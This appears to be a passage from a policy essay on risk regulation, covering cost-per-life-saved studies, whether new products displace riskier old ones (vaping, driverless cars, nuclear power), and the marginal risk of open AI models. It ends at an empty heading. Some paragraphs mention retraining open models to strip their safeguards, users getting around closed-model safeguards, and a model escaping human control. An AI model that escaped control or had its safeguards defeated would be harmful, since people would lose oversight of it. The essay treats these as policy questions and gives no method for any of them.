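*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published economic analyses of 587 ways to reduce the chance of early death in the United States, ranging from vaccinations and advice on quitting smoking to car safety and limits on benzene. The researchers calculated each measure's net cost per year of life saved, adjusting the published estimates to the same definitions where they could. The cheapest measures saved more money than they cost. The median was $42,000 per life-year, but costs differed enormously among the three main categories.

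| Category | Median cost per life-year | Life-years that $1 million buys at that price |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 | 53 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 | 21 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 | 0.4 |

On these figures, a typical medical measure saves about 147 times as many years of life per dollar as a typical toxin control. But each median is the middle item on a list of published estimates, so a measure that nobody adopted counts as much as one that covers the whole country. Some measures also appear more than once. Controlling arsenic at glass plants is listed at both $2.3 million and $51 million per life-year because two sets of analysts studied it and disagreed.

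### The claim of 60,200 lives

Tammy Tengs and John Graham, who directed the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, then asked how many more lives the same money could save. For 185 measures with national data, they estimated the share of the target population that received each one in 1992. They concluded that moving spending from measures that saved few lives per dollar to those that saved more could save 60,200 more lives a year at no extra cost, or save as many lives as before for $31.1 billion a year less. Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder".

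Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown, was the most thorough critic. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling 2002) traced the environmental measures back to the original analyses. Ninety of the 185 were toxin controls that would have been the EPA's responsibility, and the agency had put only 11 of them into effect. It had rejected or never proposed most of the other 79, and a court had overturned its bans on 21 asbestos products. Rules that were not in effect required no spending, so there was no money to move from them to something better.

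This matters only if the study counted those measures as real spending. Tengs told the Senate that she and Graham had assumed zero use for only 20 of the 185. Even if all 20 were environmental, they must have assumed partial use of at least 59 measures that no agency required. Tengs explained that, according to experts she had consulted, companies might have adopted some of these measures anyway. Heinzerling found this implausible, since a company has little reason to voluntarily adopt controls that cost millions of dollars per life saved and mostly benefit other people.

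Her second objection is that more than half of the potential gain was in medicine and most of the rest was in injury prevention, while less than 2 percent was available from moving the EPA's regulatory resources around within the agency. Yet Graham cited the study to Congress as evidence that "a smarter regulatory system" could protect the public better for less money. Much of the medical gain would have to come from changes such as more doctors advising patients to stop smoking, and weakening a rule on benzene would not bring those changes about.

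A follower of Breyer could answer that the 2 percent figure is irrelevant, because Breyer wanted to move money out of toxin control altogether and into medicine. This reply is fair, but it makes the conclusion depend even more on somebody having the power to make such transfers.

Heinzerling also objected to what the study counted. It left out illnesses that do not kill, damage to ecosystems, and any deaths that analysts could not quantify, which in toxin control often meant all deaths except those from cancer. It also discounted future years of life by 5 percent a year, so a year of life 42 years away counted as about an eighth of a year now. At that rate, a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than one death today. Because cancers often appear decades after exposure, discounting makes preventing them look expensive.

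She also objects that Tengs and Graham considered moving money only between programmes that save lives, and not from subsidies for mining or tobacco or from what Americans spend on leaf blowers. If the aim is to save as many lives as possible, it is odd to look for the money first in programmes that already save some. The same objection can be made to anyone who wants to fund work on an existing harm by giving up a rule on a new risk.

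### How Tengs replied

In her Senate testimony, Tengs denied that the research was an indictment of regulation. "These papers are simply not focussed on the EPA," she said. In *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, Tengs (2002) restated the result more modestly, saying that moving resources from less to more cost-effective measures would save more lives for the same money.

Tengs also defended the study's methods, and Heinzerling (2002) goes through her points in *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response*. Tengs argued that nobody could know whether the measures were representative of all life-saving measures, and that comparing only life-saving programmes made scientific sense. She argued that medical and safety measures have uncounted benefits too, so the study was not clearly biased against environmental ones. She defended discounting by citing an expert panel on cost-effectiveness in medicine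 that supported it. She added the standard argument that without discounting, it would always seem better to invest the money and save more lives later, so nobody would ever spend it.

Heinzerling agreed that other measures also have uncounted benefits, but thought the omission hurt environmental rules more, because a pollution limit protects ecosystems and a helmet law does not. She also replied that 81 of the 90 toxin controls came from legal provisions that were already obsolete, so this half of the sample was certainly unrepresentative. In her earlier article, she had pointed out that people cannot postpone pollution control as the investment argument requires, because they cannot prevent today's exposure thirty years from now.

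Neither side settled how much of the 60,200 depended on imaginary spending. Tengs and Graham did not publish how widely they had assumed each measure was used, and Heinzerling conceded that without those data her charge had been "little more than speculation". The evidence is firmer for the asbestos bans, which a related report by Tengs listed as fully in use. The precise total deserves little confidence, but most of the criticism does not undermine the broader finding that some measures save far more life per dollar than others. That finding gives no reason to think that blocking an environmental rule would save anyone.

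### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists use much the same reasoning to choose between causes. They ask how much good it would do to solve a problem (its scale), how few resources it already gets (its neglectedness), and how much progress additional resources would bring (its tractability). A common way to make this precise is to multiply three ratios:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar)

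The middle terms cancel, leaving the economists' quantity. The formula also shows how costs per life could differ as they did for the official with $10 million to spend. Suppose governments already spend $20 billion a year on the harm that kills 40,000 people and $5 million on the new risk with 100 expected deaths, and that spending 1 percent more on either would prevent 0.1 percent of its deaths. Saving another life then costs $5 million for the existing harm ($200 million for 40 lives) and $500,000 for the new risk ($50,000 for a tenth of an expected life). The existing harm is 400 times larger but already gets 4,000 times as much money, so the next dollar prevents ten times as many expected deaths if it is spent on the new risk.

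This is a more general form of Morgenstern's suspicion about neglected problems. It helps explain why 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to effective altruists, has long ranked AI and engineered pandemics among the most pressing problems. But the method does not always favour new risks, since the movement also pays for malaria nets, a cheap and well-tested remedy for a very old harm.

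The scale, neglectedness and tractability framework is weakest on tractability when applied to a new risk. Multiplying scale by neglectedness gives a large number for almost any possible catastrophe that few people work on, but that number doesn't matter if more work would achieve nothing. A problem may be neglected because people have overlooked it, or because nobody has found anything useful to do about it. Neglectedness also falls as funding grows, so a cause that was a bargain when it had $5 million may be an ordinary one when it has $5 billion.

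### Counting the lives and moving the money

All these rankings depend on estimates of what each measure achieves, which are hardest to get for new risks. Tengs and colleagues could include only measures for which someone had already published costs and effects. Morgenstern saw the same problem inside the EPA, where established programmes had years of monitoring data to justify their budgets and a programme on an emerging problem had almost none. A new risk can rank low or be left out because nobody has studied it yet.

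Even when estimates exist, they can differ too much to be useful. Breyer himself noted that two scientifically plausible models of the risk from aflatoxin, a poison made by mould on peanuts and grain, differed by a factor of 40,000. That is about as large as the gap in cost per life saved between his cabin fire rule and his hazardous waste rule. Aflatoxin may be an extreme case, but an official cannot rank a rule whose cost per life saved could be $100,000 or $4 billion.

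Requiring such numbers before an agency may act can also hold up needed regulation. In *Getting Our Priorities Straight* (2001), the law professor David Driesen examines two American statutes, on toxic substances and on pesticides, that make the EPA weigh costs against benefits. He reports that the agency had regulated only a handful of substances under them, out of more than 10,000 chemicals that might need it. The requirement gave companies a reason to resist handing over data on health effects, since the agency could not show a benefit without the data.

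The other requirement is a decision-maker who can move the money. Driesen complained that critics of regulation talk about misallocated "social resources" without saying whether they mean the government's money or regulated companies' money. According to GAO's *Meeting Public Expectations With Limited Resources* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, private companies and households bore 63 percent of the cost of American pollution control in 1987, and the EPA bore about 8 percent.

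The agency had limited control even over its own share. It could shift up to $1 million between programmes within one appropriation without formal approval from Congress, but moving money between appropriations needed the agreement of both Congress and the White House budget office. Vaccination was in another department's budget. Breyer's group would have had the power to transfer money there, but Congress never created the group.

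Congress can set priorities across programmes, and it has sometimes done so without abandoning the smaller risk. Driesen describes how the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to regulate major sources of toxic air pollution first and smaller sources later. Congress also barred lawsuits over the order in which the agency took up the major sources, because arguing about a ranking can take years without reducing pollution.

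A legislator who votes against a rule on a new risk usually moves no money toward reducing the larger harm. If the rule would have made a factory buy a $10 million filter, the factory keeps the $10 million. It may cut its prices, spend the money on advertising or new products, or pay it to shareholders. A vaccination clinic gets some of it only if the legislature also taxes the factory or increases the clinic's budget.

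## When a rule on the new keeps an older danger in place

A rule on a new risk can make an older harm worse even if it takes no money away from reducing that harm, because people may keep using a more dangerous old product. Replogle made this displacement argument about e-bikes and cars. Peter Huber made it about American law in general in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983). He thought Congress had built a system that protected old dangers from safer competitors.

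### Standards for old risks, permission for new ones

Huber distinguished two ways of regulating. Under standard-setting, a company operates as it chooses until an agency orders a change, which the agency must justify. Under screening, the company needs permission before it starts and must prove that its product is acceptable. Congress mostly used standards for old risks and screening for new ones. Cars and coal plants had to meet standards, while new aircraft and nuclear plants needed a licence. The EPA screened new pesticides but left most old ones alone.

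The choice of procedure matters most when nobody knows how dangerous something is. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace standards, must show that a risk is significant before it can act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 1980 case about benzene. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a new food additive off the market just because nobody has proved it safe.

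Screening also makes the applicant pay for the evidence. If the tests for a pesticide licence cost $20 million and the manufacturer expects to earn $19 million, it won't apply, even if the pesticide is harmless. Delay also costs the applicant money, whereas a company facing a new standard saves money until the agency issues it. Standards usually have to be affordable for the industry too. OSHA estimated that its limit on cotton dust would leave 15 percent of textile workers with byssinosis, a lung disease, but it didn't set a stricter limit because that would have cost the industry too much.

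Huber proposed that agencies compare a new product with the one it would replace, which the law often forbade. The FDA took ten years to approve the sweetener aspartame, and it could not legally have approved it for being safer than saccharin, which Congress had kept legal by a special act. The United States had also banned cyclamates, another group of sweeteners, while allowing saccharin. Canada had done the reverse, so Huber concluded that one of the two countries had banned the safer product.

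Huber's example of drink bottles is less convincing. The FDA banned bottles made of a plastic called acrylonitrile because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink, and it had no power to consider that glass bottles under pressure can explode. Before plastic bottles arrived, exploding glass had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year. But Huber gave no evidence that the ban sent bottlers back to glass, and they could have switched to another plastic.

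### Why legislatures are harder on the new

Huber doubted the common explanation that the law treats new risks more strictly because we know less about them, since experts were also unsure about hazards as old as asbestos and wood fires. He also doubted that fear of rare catastrophes explained the stricter treatment, because old technologies cause those too. He found some merit in the economist Robert Crandall's suggestion that the older industrial states were using strict rules on new plants to hold back their rivals in the South and West.

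Huber's own explanation was that Congress thinks it is cheaper to exclude a new risk than to reduce an old one. Cleaning up an old factory costs its owner money, and customers complain if a familiar product disappears. Excluding a new product seems to hurt no one, because the people who would have benefited don't know what they missed. If a patient dies because a drug is still awaiting approval, the family may never find out that the drug existed. Huber thought this belief was bad economics but made sense for a politician, since people don't complain to Congress about losses they don't know about.

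### How much of the use has to be replacement

Huber wrote that most new products substitute for old ones instead of adding to them, and that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer" than what they replace. These are separate claims, and the displacement argument needs a number for each. Suppose people use a new product N times, with a risk per use of r(new), and a share s of those uses replaces an old product whose risk per use is r(old). Total harm then changes by:

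N × (r(new) − s × r(old))

The new product causes N × r(new) of harm and prevents N × s × r(old). Total harm therefore falls only if s is larger than r(new) ÷ r(old). If the new product is one fifth as dangerous as the old one, more than 20 percent of its use must replace use of the old one.

For example, suppose the old product kills 10 people per million uses and the new one kills 2. If half of a million uses of the new product replace uses of the old one, the new product causes 2 deaths and prevents 5. If only a tenth do, it causes 2 and prevents 1, so total deaths rise even though the new product is five times safer. Huber's proposed comparison of aspartame with saccharin would have supplied the two risks, r(new) and r(old), but not s, the share of uses that are replacements. Some people who drink diet soda would otherwise have drunk water, so not every use of aspartame replaces a use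 of saccharin.

### New cars, old cars and old power plants

A rule can also make a new product safer while discouraging people from buying it. In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht pointed out that stricter emission standards raise the price of new cars, so some owners keep their older, dirtier cars longer. Robert Stavins, another economist, later made the same criticism of rules that are stricter for new power plants than for existing ones. One of Huber's examples of this unequal treatment was the Clean Air Act, which screened major new sources of pollution but only set standards for old ones.

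A made-up example shows when this effect is large enough to make a rule backfire. Suppose 100 people own old cars that each emit 10 units of pollution a year, and 20 of them are about to replace them with new cars that each emit 4. Total pollution would then be 880 units a year. A stricter standard cuts each new car's emissions to 2 units but raises its price.

- If all 20 still buy a new car, pollution falls to 840.
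- If 15 do, it is 880, the same as without the stricter standard.
- If only 12 do, it rises to 904.

So the standard increases pollution in the first year only if the higher price puts off more than a quarter of the buyers. This example favours the displacement argument, because almost every new car replaces an old one, yet the rule is still worth having if sales fall moderately. The effect on cars is also mostly temporary, because old cars wear out. An old power plant can run for decades with repairs, so its owner can avoid building a new one for longer. In both cases the government could also tighten the rules on old equipment, though Huber would have predicted that it would be afraid to.

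### Nuclear power and coal

Huber complained that one agency assessed the risks of nuclear power and another assessed the risks of coal, and that neither had to compare the two. He suspected that strict rules on the safer source were driving production towards the more dangerous one, but he declined to say which source was safer.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, is much less cautious. It estimates that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster caused roughly 35 deaths soon after the accident and about 4,000 from later cancers. Respiratory illness caused by coal-fired power killed an estimated 23,600 Americans in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010. The article considers replacing every American coal plant with Soviet reactors and operators, and concludes that the country could have up to three Chernobyls a year and still save thousands of lives. With three a year, the switch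 would save about 11,500 lives based on the 2004 figure, but only about 1,100 based on the 2010 figure.

The comparison is still striking, because the Soviet Union had a single disaster of this kind with about a dozen such reactors. It also answers the objection that Western nuclear plants are safe only because the rules are strict. Their safety record depends on layers of backup equipment, procedures and training, so it can't show what would happen without them. The thought experiment instead assumes reactors with hardly any of that protection.

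The answer depends more on what a new reactor would replace. r(old) is high if the reactor replaces a coal plant, but lower if it replaces a gas plant or a wind farm. r(old) can also change over time. The American death toll from coal fell by 44 percent in six years, which the article attributes to tighter controls. Regulating coal therefore reduced the benefit of replacing it with nuclear power.

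### E-cigarettes and smoking

With vaping, the main uncertainty is s, the share of vapers who would otherwise be smoking. Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, observed that regulators did not know whether e-cigarettes helped smokers to quit. Cochrane, a research network that reviews medical evidence, has since found that they do, and more effectively than nicotine patches or gum. But the trials it reviewed recruited smokers, so they can't show what s is among all vapers.

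Suppose vaping is a fifth as harmful as smoking. If 30 of every 100 vapers would otherwise smoke, vaping causes as much harm as 20 smokers would and prevents the harm of 30. If only 10 would otherwise smoke, it adds the net harm of 10 smokers. For someone who both vapes and smokes, only the cigarettes they have given up count as prevented harm. A teenager who starts with vaping and moves on to cigarettes makes the balance worse, because the later smoking is part of the harm vaping causes.

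The people who benefit may also not be the people who are harmed. A middle-aged smoker who switches to vaping gains years of life, while a teenager who would never have smoked only takes on a risk. Hansson's point about who bears a risk applies here, since the smoker's gain doesn't make up for the teenager's loss. But a rule can treat the two differently. An age limit on sales mostly stops vaping that doesn't replace smoking, so a larger share of the vaping that remains does replace it. A ban on all e-cigarettes stops both, so the displacement argument is much stronger against the ban than against the age limit.

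### Driverless cars

The evidence on r(new) is best for driverless cars, or at least those run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with police records for human drivers, adjusted for where in each city its cars drive most. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82 percent fewer. Crashes involving a serious injury or death were 95 percent less common.

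These are the company's own figures, but the result has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early comparison over 7.1 million miles that found 80 percent fewer injury crashes. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than even the newest human-driven cars, so the age of the average human-driven car and its lack of modern safety equipment do not fully explain the difference.

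In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, published an outside check. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. The second reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers.

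Much less is known about s. Robotaxis drive many miles with nobody inside, on the way to a passenger or waiting for one. Abdelhalim (2026) found in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* that Waymo's cars carried a passenger for only 53.6 percent of their miles in California up to the end of 2025. If the passengers would otherwise have driven their own cars over the same distance, s can't be higher than 53.6 percent. The table shows how much replacement is needed before total harm falls, assuming the Californian share holds elsewhere.

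| Measure | Reduction per mile | Share of all Waymo miles that must replace human driving | Share of passenger miles that must replace private driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 95% | 5% | 10% |
| Injury claims, against the newest cars | 90% | 10% | 19% |
| Any reported injury (Waymo) | 82% | 18% | 33% |
| Injury crashes (IIHS) | 81% | 19% | 35% |
| Police-reportable crashes (IIHS) | 68% | 32% | 60% |

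Waymo reduces serious injuries overall if at least one passenger mile in ten would otherwise have been driven in a private car, which is very likely. In San Francisco, however, its rate of police-reportable crashes is only 35 percent lower than that of human drivers, so at least 65 percent of all Waymo miles would have to replace human-driven miles to keep the total number of these crashes from rising. That is impossible if the passengers come from private cars, because Waymo's cars drive too many of their miles empty. Police-reportable crashes there could therefore rise even while injuries fall. The result is better if the passengers would otherwise have taken an Uber, because human ride-hailing drivers also cover more than 40 percent of their miles without a passenger, and replacing a ride removes the empty miles that go with it.

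However, the little evidence available doesn't show Waymo replacing Uber rides. YipitData, which analyses consumer receipts, followed 268 regular Uber customers who started using Waymo in the second half of 2025. Their Uber trips fell by 13.8 percent, but trips by similar customers who never tried Waymo fell by 13.2 percent. The new Waymo users took 11 percent more rides in total. Receipts can't show whether those extra rides replaced drives or bus journeys, or were trips people wouldn't otherwise have taken, and the 268 were unusually heavy users. San Francisco's experience with Uber and Lyft suggests that some may have replaced bus journeys. Mass Transit, a trade magazine, cites local studies that attributed two-thirds of the growth in traffic between 2010 and 2016 to ride-hailing, largely because it was quicker and easier than buses or rail.

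The evidence makes a good case against banning Waymo from the cities where it already operates, but it doesn't support exempting driverless cars in general. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Other companies don't, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. The institute's president, David Harkey, said that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. A rule requiring every company to report its mileage would supply the missing values of r(new). The displacement argument has almost no force against such a rule, because it would keep few, if any, passengers in human-driven cars.

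Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), responded to the study with a consistency argument. He complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept human drivers' safety record. That may be true, but displacement is a better argument for his side because it concerns the injuries that driverless cars could prevent.

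### Who has to show that the new replaces the old

In *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, the law professors Gillette and Krier (1990) treat Huber's claim as conditional. If a new technology is safer than what it would displace, discouraging it increases total risk. Huber had argued that courts get this wrong because they hear from a technology's victims but not from the people it saved. He didn't trust companies to speak for the people saved, since they would claim to have reduced risk whether or not they had. Gillette and Krier reply that claiming a benefit is different from giving reliable evidence for it, and that a company facing a lawsuit has a strong incentive to find that evidence.

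It seems reasonable to ask the same of a company that wants a legislature not to regulate its product, since the company is often best placed to find out what its customers used before. But companies don't always share what they know. The California reports Abdelhalim used were heavily redacted because the operators had claimed confidentiality.

Gillette and Krier also give a reason to suspect that early estimates of r(new) are too low. They imagine a manager who can make an almost certain $1 million in profit or prevent an accident that has a 1 percent chance of costing $100 million. The two options have the same expected value, but the manager will prefer the profit, because nobody can see an accident that didn't happen. The bias grows when the harm would take decades to appear. A company's sincere belief that its product is safer than the old one may therefore rest on very little research.

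### Early rules and entrenched industries

Huber assumed that the law is strict with new risks, but Wansley, writing 33 years later, found that American agencies had mostly failed to regulate hydraulic fracturing (fracking), e-cigarettes and driverless cars. To issue a rule, an agency must answer public comments, estimate costs and benefits, and be ready to defend the rule in court. It can seldom do any of this well for a technology whose effects nobody has measured, so it waits. Meanwhile the industry grows, hires lobbyists and forms a trade association. By the time the agency has its evidence, the industry may be strong enough to block the rule.

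The public can become attached to a technology too. Wansley suggests that if mobile phones had turned out to cause cancer, the government could probably have restricted them in the early 1990s, when few Americans had one. Restricting them now would be much harder, even if the phone companies did not oppose it. He is less comfortable with this part of the argument, because a rule that most people would later oppose may be undemocratic even if it is wise.

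Huber and Wansley both think that established industries are hard to regulate. Huber concludes that we should let safer newcomers compete with them. But a newcomer that succeeds becomes an established industry, and if its risks turn out to be worse than expected, it will be as hard to regulate as the one it replaced. The displacement formula treats r(new) as a fixed number. When that number is uncertain, an early rule has some extra value because it keeps open the option of a stricter one later.

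The historian David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people know too little about a technology to control it well, and later too many interests depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the record is better than this suggests. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads but eventually cleaned them up, and the fall in deaths from coal is another example of late regulation working. Entrenchment delays regulation and makes it more expensive, but doesn't always prevent it. People still die during the delay, and catching up later works only if the damage is reversible.

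Wansley proposes that the regulator temporarily ban the new product except in experiments it organises, after which it would have to write a rule or lift the ban. An experiment could measure s directly, for instance by giving some smokers e-cigarettes and comparing them with other smokers. But a temporary ban has the drawback Huber warned about, since people keep using the old product until the ban ends. This does little harm while few people would use the new product anyway, but the harm rises quickly once many would. Wansley accepts that his method doesn't suit harms that take decades to appear, and that experiments on catastrophic risks may be impossible or unethical.

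In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that lawmakers should do less about new technologies. He says that new technologies since the printing press have set off the same cycle of wonder, fear and hasty legislation, and that general laws on fraud, contracts and injury can already deal with most of the harm. In his view, early rules lock in designs before anyone knows which are best, and they protect large companies from small rivals. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another small network, said it did not have the means to comply.

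Dickinson and Wansley both cite the legal scholar Thomas McGarity on how slow and burdensome rulemaking has become. Wansley concludes that agencies will miss their chance to act, while Dickinson concludes that a bad early rule will stay in force long after its assumptions are out of date. Both can be right, and a rule with an expiry date would partly address both concerns.

How far general law can replace early rules depends on the kind of harm. Huber praised the old system of lawsuits because it dealt only with harm that had already happened, though he admitted that it often placed an impossible burden of proof on the injured. Lawsuits work fairly well for driverless cars, because a crash has an identifiable victim and a known date, the car's sensors have usually recorded it, and there is a rich company to sue. But a person who develops lung disease after thirty years of using several brands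 of e-cigarette would have to prove which of them caused it, if any did, and the companies responsible may no longer exist.

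## Judging a new risk by what it adds

The displacement argument doesn't work for a product that leaves the older danger in place, but its makers can still argue that the product adds little risk. In recent years, researchers have developed this small-addition argument in most detail for AI models that anyone can download.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how customers use it and cut off anyone who abuses it. It loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then run the model at home and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the company can't recall the copies. Some people therefore wanted to restrict models with published weights, usually called open models. Others replied that criminals already had search engines, Photoshop and hacking tools.

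*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed settling such disputes by estimating the marginal risk of open models. Two of its 25 authors, Seth Lazar and Arvind Narayanan, had criticised the 2023 statement on extinction.

### Six steps, applied to software flaws

One of their worked examples is the use of AI to search software for security flaws. The analysis has six steps:

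1. Say exactly what the threat is. Here, attackers automate the search for flaws in other people's software. They range from lone hackers to teams that work for governments.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had automatic tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks. They also have a built-in advantage, since they need only one flaw and the defender has to guard against all of them.
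3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders run the same tools on their own software and fix what they find. Some companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and careful ones build several layers of protection.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 the authors knew of no attackers who had successfully automated the search with one. They also doubted that keeping a model closed would help much, because its owner can't easily tell a criminal looking for flaws from an engineer doing the same.
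5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition. Defenders can use AI too, and researchers had already used language models to improve a popular fuzzer.
6. State the assumptions. The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. They also assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

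They concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same six steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. That harm was also old. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them by 2020. But once someone retrains an open model to depict a particular person, people with no skill can use it. Many of these models run on a phone, so governments can't realistically stop them from spreading. So even when the existing harm is large, a new technology may add a lot to it.

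Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of how people might misuse open models, and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. They said the studies might well have been right, but were not enough on their own to show that open models had increased the risk. Some defenders of open models make the stronger claim that the added risk is small, but a gap in the evidence doesn't support that either.

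The paper lists the method's limits. The method doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of open models, and it can't deal with dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The paper also leaves out the possibility that an AI might escape human control.

### What better models did to the evidence

The assumption about attack and defence has become less plausible. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, reports that the company's Astra model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

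The evidence on biological weapons has shifted too. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues cited two recent studies in which a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because the company could not yet tell whether the model had crossed the threshold at which its own rules required them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a sign of how hard it is for a company to judge even its own models. The brief comes from GovAI, a London nonprofit that researches AI governance.

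Astra and Claude are closed models, so neither case shows how much risk open models add. But the low estimate for hacking applied to the models of early 2024, and using it now would require redoing the fourth, fifth and sixth steps.

Official bodies have adopted the idea of marginal risk without settling what to compare a model with. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, which a large group of scientists wrote for governments, uses the concept. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies appears to let a company compare its model with open models when deciding how well to protect the model's weights from theft. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether a company may make this comparison when deciding how well to protect the public from the model.

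### One model, four baselines

The choice of baseline can change the answer completely. Suppose analysts could estimate how many successful cyberattacks would occur in a year, depending on the best tool attackers had. The figures are invented.

| Best tool available to attackers | Attacks a year | Attacks added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Software from before modern AI | 100 | 53 |
| The company's previous model | 130 | 23 |
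| The best open model | 140 | 13 |
| A competitor's model with weak safeguards | 150 | 3 |
| The new model | 153 | – |

The company could truthfully announce that its model adds 53 percent to the danger or that it adds 2 percent. If the competitor's model is already on sale, the 2 percent figure better estimates what this release will change. The 53 percent figure measures how much danger AI has added altogether. A company deciding whether to release the model mostly needs the 2 percent figure. A legislature needs both, because a law can also cover the competitor's model.

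Companies use both kinds of baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with Californian and European law, compares the help a model gives novices in making biological or chemical weapons with the help available from 2021 tools. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for novel biological or chemical weapons, and its example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Even these two fixed baselines differ, since ChatGPT came out between 2021 and 2023. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, which reviews the companies' policies, developers are inconsistent about saying which baseline they use.

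Kapoor and colleagues warn that users have found ways around the safeguards on closed models, so an analyst comparing open and closed release has to check how well those safeguards work before treating closed release as the safe option.

### Ten small steps

A baseline that moves with each release has another problem. Suppose ten models in a row each raise the risk of some attack by 5 percent over the level just before. The total after ten releases is:

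1.05 × 1.05 × … × 1.05 (ten times) = 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

If five companies each release two models a year, and each release raises the risk by 5 percent over the previous level, the risk rises by 63 percent in a year. A rule that allowed each release to add up to 10 percent would let all ten through, but it would block a single model that added the whole 63 percent at once. A company could therefore pass the test by releasing more often in smaller steps. A fixed limit of 25 percent above the original level would block the fifth release, because 1.05⁵ is about 1.28.

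Real risks grow less regularly than this. Defences may improve between releases, and a new model may partly replace an older one instead of adding to its risk, so the total could rise more slowly or even fall. The only way to find out is to measure the total. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total by the time it becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned of "risk creep".

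### Competitors as the baseline

Some companies go further and reserve the right to weaken their own safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which are their rules for testing dangerous models and deciding when to release them. Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred to competitors' models in this way, openly or by implication: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

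Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave much of a justification. Anthropic reasoned that if another company passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI argued that such a competitor would raise the risk for everyone and so limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. When OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025, it attached four conditions to any adjustment: it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism.

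The basic reasoning is plausible, because refusing to help a terrorist protects nobody if they can get the same help elsewhere. But Williams and colleagues show that total risk would stay the same only under conditions that often don't hold.

For deliberate misuse, the argument holds only if attackers know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. GovAI's researchers question the first two conditions. An attacker may know only the famous model, and moving from a closed model to an open one can take hardware and skill. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths and an attacker can combine them.

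The number of accidents grows with the number of users. Suppose a careless chatbot's bad health advice seriously harms one user in a million. A careless competitor with 100 million users then harms 100 people. If a company with 200 million users lowers its safeguards to the same level, it harms another 200, the same number it would harm if the competitor were careful.

The case for matching competitors is weaker still when the danger is that a model escapes human control. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping, the second nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes, from 1 percent to 1.99 percent. The second adds less risk if both models would fail for the same reason, but it could add more if escaped models could help each other.

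To judge how much risk its own model adds, a company also has to know how capable the other model is and how well its maker protects it. Companies keep some of their safeguards secret and have no rigorous way to evaluate even their own. They are also under pressure to reach the conclusion that saves them money. OpenAI has promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, but this only requires them to be slightly stronger than those of the least careful company.

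### The companies' rules in 2026

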